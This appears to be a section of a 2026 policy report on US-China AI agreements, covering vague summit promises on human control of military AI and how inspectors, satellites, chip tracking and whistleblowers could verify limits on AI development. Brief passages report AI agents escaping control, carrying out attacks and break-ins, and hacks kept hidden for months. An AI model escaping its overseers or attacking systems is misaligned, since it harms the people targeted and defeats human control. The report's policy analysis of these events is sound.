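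Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he also said "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference, so he apparently saw no contradiction between a safety agreement and a race.

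### Human control of military AI

The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent in a CNBC interview on November 20. He described the understanding on military AI in several ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a person involved.

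The effect of a rule requiring people to be involved in military decisions made by AI would depend heavily on which decisions it covered. If it covered every decision, it could apply to a missile defence system that has only seconds to respond, or a drone choosing a target after losing contact with its operator. If it covered only the launch of major operations, it would forbid letting AI launch them alone, which few governments would want to do anyway. The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is involved but may not be making a real judgement.

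VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice. He said that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. A government with that aim has a strong reason to keep the meaning of "involved" vague.

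The leaders could have put such a promise in writing, since Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed up to a declaration that same day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The public record doesn't show why they left out military AI. Putin may not have agreed, officials may not have had time to settle the wording, or Xi may have said something more general than Bessent remembered.

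An earlier promise on human control was clearer. President Biden met Xi in Lima on November 16, 2024, and both governments affirmed in published statements the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

| Statement | How the public learned of it | What it commits the governments to | What it leaves open |
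|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Both governments published it | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | How anyone could check; AI that advises the people who decide |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments published it, using different terms | To talk again and set up a channel | What counts as an incident; any duty to report one |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Bessent described it on television | On his account, human involvement in at least major operations | The exact wording; China's confirmation |
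| Joint guardrails, November 2026 | Trump announced them to reporters | To agree on something | The content and the date |

The Biden-Xi statement is narrow and required little change. The United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that a person would always take part in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty, and outside inspectors can't tell how a country would decide to use nuclear weapons. But both governments used nearly the same words, so officials and other governments can quote China's promise back to it. They can't do that with the Shenzhen understanding. If Beijing later said that Xi had promised only to keep AI under human control in general, Bessent's interview would not prove otherwise.

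The Shenzhen understanding could still be useful because it covers far more weapons than the nuclear statement, and officials could turn it into a written rule at a later meeting. Telling the public about it also makes it slightly harder for the Trump administration to change course. The risk is that American commanders or voters will wrongly believe China has accepted a limit and make decisions on that basis.

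### Summit declarations and the United Nations

Texts that many governments sign tend to be vaguer still, because each additional government has to satisfy its own public. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations, including China, endorsed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the declaration had too little on global governance and national security.

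More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration promoted wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation on making it secure and trustworthy, but set no limits on frontier models. The wider support seems to have come more from leaving out the issues that divided governments than from resolving them.

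Military AI has divided governments more clearly. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on its responsible use, and the United States and China both declined. One of the declaration's main points was human responsibility for weapons. Nine months later, Bessent presented a similar principle as a major achievement of Trump's trip. The United States and China may be more willing to accept a rule they make with each other than one they share with dozens of other governments, although the declaration was also longer and more detailed.

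The United Nations has concentrated on research and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can order a government or company to do anything. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition. The panel could still make later agreements easier by giving governments, particularly those that can't test frontier models themselves, a common account of the evidence.

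Sam Altman and Dario Amodei presented their warnings to the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, the Associated Press reported. The council can impose binding obligations on states, which the General Assembly generally can't. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and the two chief executives could only brief the members. The briefing let every government on the council hear directly from the companies but didn't commit any government to act.

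### What incidents and refusals changed

Trump and Xi agreed to a US-China dialogue in May 2026, and officials were already planning it when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on July 21. That summer's agent attacks therefore did not start the talks. They are more likely to have influenced the agenda. By September, the United States was proposing an alert system for dangerous AI incidents. Bessent said future talks could cover terrorists or criminals obtaining cyber or biological weapons, as well as AI agents that nobody can control. Agents had already escaped that summer, so he could cite real examples of the last risk.

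Public knowledge of those attacks also gave the two governments something to discuss without revealing secrets. The companies had described most of the incidents themselves, so neither government had to admit a failure by its own military or intelligence services. A channel for warning each other about accidents fits within both countries' win-sets because neither side has to slow down or stop trying to win in order to use it.

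Proposals to limit AI's capabilities made much less progress. Trump publicly rejected them in September, while China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to protect America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews. After these statements, neither government could easily propose a joint slowdown without seeming to accept its rival's argument. The September texts contain no limits on training, computing power or the release of models. The public refusals probably reflected what both leaders already wanted, so they don't fully explain the omission.

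Trump's promise of joint guardrails in November suggests that his earlier refusals had not constrained him much. He changed his position in about two months, after his party lost the midterm elections. KJZZ also linked the announcement to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that leaders can often back away from their public statements with little political damage. But he had not yet accepted any actual restriction, so his supporters had little to punish him for.

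Trump had also left himself a way to reconcile the two positions. According to VOA, he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That opposition would not rule out a deal between two countries. His administration had asked the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the guardrails in writing without asking the other members to sign.

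## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

If the United States and China sign an agreement to limit AI, each government will want to check that the other is complying. Inspectors could help, but an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see secrets the host country has good reason to keep.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Countries could save a lot of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. A country could remove fears that it is secretly cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that countries refuse such inspections because they would expose other secrets too. Inspections have to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

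Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of their AI training runs. A country that cheats gains 30, but the other country makes it lose 60 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 30 − 60d on average, so d must be at least 0.5 to deter it. The agreement is worth 25 to each country, but each loses secrets worth 40d to inspections. A country will accept inspections only if 40d is no more than 25, so d can't exceed 0.625. So a chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.625 deters cheating and is acceptable to both countries.

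If the inspections are more revealing and cause a loss of 60d, a country will accept a detection rate of only about 0.42, which is too low to deter cheating. The two countries then can't reach an agreement, even though both would gain from one.

| Chance of detection | Average gain from cheating | Security cost at 40d | Security cost at 60d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
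| 0.6 | −6 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.7 | −12 | 28 | 42 |

Satellites and spies can make the agreement workable, because a country can use them without the other side's help. Suppose they already detect violations at a rate of 0.2, and inspectors catch different violations, so the two rates add up. Inspections then need to contribute only 0.3, and the harm from the secrets they reveal is 60 × 0.3 = 18, which is less than 25. Negotiators can also design inspections that reveal less, which lowers the factor of 60.

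### Evidence from arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could detect one without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military planes, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

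Satellites later made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the SALT I talks succeeded after similar talks had failed in 1964. Mobile missiles were harder to see from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. A sensor at one factory could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

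The START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, also restricted what inspectors could see. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check. They could count its warheads, but covers hid the design. An inspector could therefore catch a false declaration while learning little about how the weapon worked.

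These inspections lasted only as long as both governments allowed them. The two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. But in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. American satellites could still observe Russian missile silos, but they couldn't show how many warheads each missile held.

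The Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, partly because it feared they would expose its biodefence and commercial secrets.

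Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and security offices because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and could have used what they saw. American officials wrongly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. If an AI developer turned inspectors away from a data centre, they likewise might not know whether it was hiding a violation or protecting its model from theft.

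The theory fits these cases well, but it depends on what officials believed inspections would reveal, and they sometimes exaggerated this. By the mid-1980s Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Companies that cite trade secrets may have similar motives.

### What outsiders can observe in AI

A large data centre is hard to hide, but software is easy to copy and has many civilian uses. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". How well an agreement can be verified therefore depends on which part of AI development it limits.

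| What to check | Method | Readiness | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction and power use | Satellite images, building permits, electricity records | In use now | Small or disguised sites; what the computers are doing |
| Chips | Factory records, counts by inspectors, devices that report a chip's location | Counts are possible now with access; location devices need better security | Chips sold before tracking began; smuggling |
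| Large training runs | Records of chip use, network monitors, repeating part of the work | Most methods need years of development | Undeclared chips; runs spread over many sites |
| Internal deployment | Embedded evaluators, usage logs, interviews | Depends on the developer's consent; untested between governments | Copies of the model running elsewhere |
| Algorithmic progress | Resident auditors, interviews, whistleblowers, code review | People could start soon; automated review needs work | Small experiments; ideas that nobody writes down |

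Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes them from other buildings. Epoch AI, a research group, has used satellite images and public documents to locate sites holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily being hidden.

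Smaller sites matter more when the limit on training runs is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could reach that limit in about three days, but a run 100 times larger would take them nearly ten months. Satellites alone could therefore help to enforce a high limit, but not the one proposed.

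Scher and colleagues would close the gap by requiring anyone with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them at a monitored site. At the same speed, 16 chips would take five years to reach the limit. But inspectors would have to find very small clusters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could in principle hide 100,000 chips under the sea, though repairs would be extremely difficult. An ordinary industrial building would be much easier to use.

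New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track new chips from the factory, or stop production if tracking failed. They expect searches for hidden chips to be the first method to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power. They considered only whether these measures are technically feasible, not whether companies or governments would agree to them.

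According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. How quickly a chip answers signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check whether any were used for a banned large training run. The operator would keep a record of all the work, and a verifier would rerun a sample of it in a secure data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors could also use meters to check whether the declared work explains the total electricity use. If the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run, the operator has shown that it complied.

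*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate layers of evidence: security features inside chips, monitors on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A network monitor could work like the sensor at the missile factory, checking for a banned run without showing the inspector the model. But Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could get around the three technical layers.

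*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, which would give verifiers raw evidence of how the chips were used. The proposal doesn't address undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls hardware methods in general feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

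Developers are also learning to spread training over several sites, so a cheater could combine many small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires little communication with the others, but the groups couldn't easily train a model together.

**Internal deployment.** A power meter may not clearly show whether chips are serving customers or running AI researchers, since the same chips can do both. One possible method is to keep a model's weights in one data centre and monitor that site closely. Embedded evaluators are the closest approach in use today. METR's staff could perhaps check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to build others, if their access includes the right logs. No government has given another government such access.

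A limit on computing power becomes less effective if algorithmic progress lets developers do more with each chip. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas.

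Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, or at least make violations less likely. Full-time auditors could work inside developers, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could also interview many of them. Interviews will help less as AI does more of the research. AI systems that do research are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer privacy objections.

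### Journalists, whistleblowers and public reports

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them unusually ready for use. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Governments could pay people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

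The Soviet weapons programme shows the weakness of relying on insiders. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the ban took effect, and nobody could have predicted when or whether he would. Journalists can't demand entry to a data centre, and Gemini's hacks stayed secret for about four months before a newspaper asked Google about them. Outsiders can't count the incidents that stay hidden, so they can't tell whether the detection rate from press and staff together is 0.1 or 0.6, and the absence of a story doesn't show that a developer complied.

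Public reports are more like the declarations that begin arms inspections. They commit a developer to a specific account that an evaluator with access can then test, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Without such a check, a report shows only what the developer was willing to claim. Baker and colleagues treat public sources and satellite images as supplements to stronger methods, which seems right for all three kinds of public evidence.

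### What is visible in the United States and China

Outsiders can learn a lot about how American developers behave from resignations, leaks, lawsuits and share prospectuses, but they often can't download the models themselves. Many leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, let anyone download their models, so foreigners can examine the finished models in detail. They learn much less about internal use, accidents or arguments among staff at those companies.

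The agent break-ins that became public in 2026 involved American models. Chinese agents may have been less capable or better contained, but a Chinese developer would also have found it easier to keep an attack quiet. By the end of 2025, 12 signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million advanced chips to the companies that owned them, but could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. These observations are not a systematic comparison.

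A country's openness makes its promises easier to believe. If an American developer secretly broke an international limit, an employee or reporter might well reveal it, so China would have some reassurance even without inspections. The United States would need inspectors to get the same reassurance about China. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials saw their country's openness as a disadvantage in talks with the Soviet Union and pressed for inspections that Moscow resisted.

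Inspections also harm a closed country more, because they reveal things that foreigners couldn't have read in a newspaper. Suppose press and leaks provide a detection rate of 0.4 in the United States and 0.1 in China, and that inspections do 40 units of harm to the United States and 60 to China per unit of detection. To reach a rate of 0.5, inspections must add 0.1 in the United States, which does 4 units of harm, and 0.4 in China, which does 24. China would barely accept an agreement worth 25. If the harm to China per unit of detection rose to 70, the total would be 28 and China would refuse, even if it had no intention of cheating.

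China has reasons to distrust the United States too. A free press doesn't reveal every classified project, and the US government has kept its rules for reviewing frontier models secret. Each government could make its largest training runs easier for the other to inspect by doing them at sites with no military work. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors similarly monitored reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but not military bases.

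### Whether a verified slowdown is feasible

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed halt would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips made in a few factories. They admit that governments lacked the political will, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the United States would give up its lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, so they accept costs that most governments would not. Scher and Thiergart similarly call verification of many agreements "likely feasible" if countries want it enough, mainly because physical access can replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

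Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, answer the common objection that each country would still gain by cheating, arguing that this depends on how much governments fear losing control of AI. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can harm a country more than winning would benefit it. If governments consider the harm great enough, each will stop racing whatever the other does. If they consider it smaller, each may want to stop only if the other does, and good verification could then lead both to stop. If they consider it smaller still, each would race even against a rival that had stopped. Roussel and colleagues think fear of AI is growing, but much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which don't show what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe.

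Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a country can influence whether its rival races, so it shouldn't treat the rival's choice as fixed. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may have more room to negotiate than its leaders assume.

Sceptics also doubt that governments would punish the cheating they found. A paper from NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In the earlier example, if the other side punishes only half the violations it detects, inspectors have to catch every one to deter cheating. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so,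 which supports some of this pessimism.

Even a good agreement may become harder to verify with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. A cheater could then reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In the model, verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but the reasoning strongly supports using a pause to improve verification.

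The two camps disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind. A slowdown of a year or two that covered only the largest data centres would need inspectors at a limited number of known sites. An indefinite halt that also banned research would require governments to find small clusters and monitor thousands of people, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. There is much better evidence that the limited slowdown is feasible, provided both governments admit inspectors.

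### Commitments that people can check today

| Commitment | Who can check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anyone | Whether the developer follows it |
| Not release a model | Anyone | Internal use |
| Not build a data centre above 10 megawatts | Anyone with satellite images | Smaller or disguised sites |
| Keep a declared number of chips at a site | Inspectors, if the host admits them | Chips elsewhere |
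| Delay a training run or the internal use of a model | Embedded evaluators with access to the right records | Work on systems they can't see |
| Keep training runs below a set size | Inspectors, but only in part | Undeclared or scattered chips |
| Report every serious incident | Nobody reliably | Incidents that harm no outsider |
| Stop research on better algorithms | Nobody reliably | Small experiments |
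| Keep people involved in military decisions | Nobody outside the armed forces | How the decisions are really made |

The United States and China could begin with a trial count of chips at one data centre in each country. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, before either country had ratified the treaty limiting the size of such tests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues cite this experiment in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) and consider verification research well suited to cooperation between rivals. A trial would show both governments how much an inspector can learn by accident, which they would need to know before agreeing to inspections at more sensitive sites.
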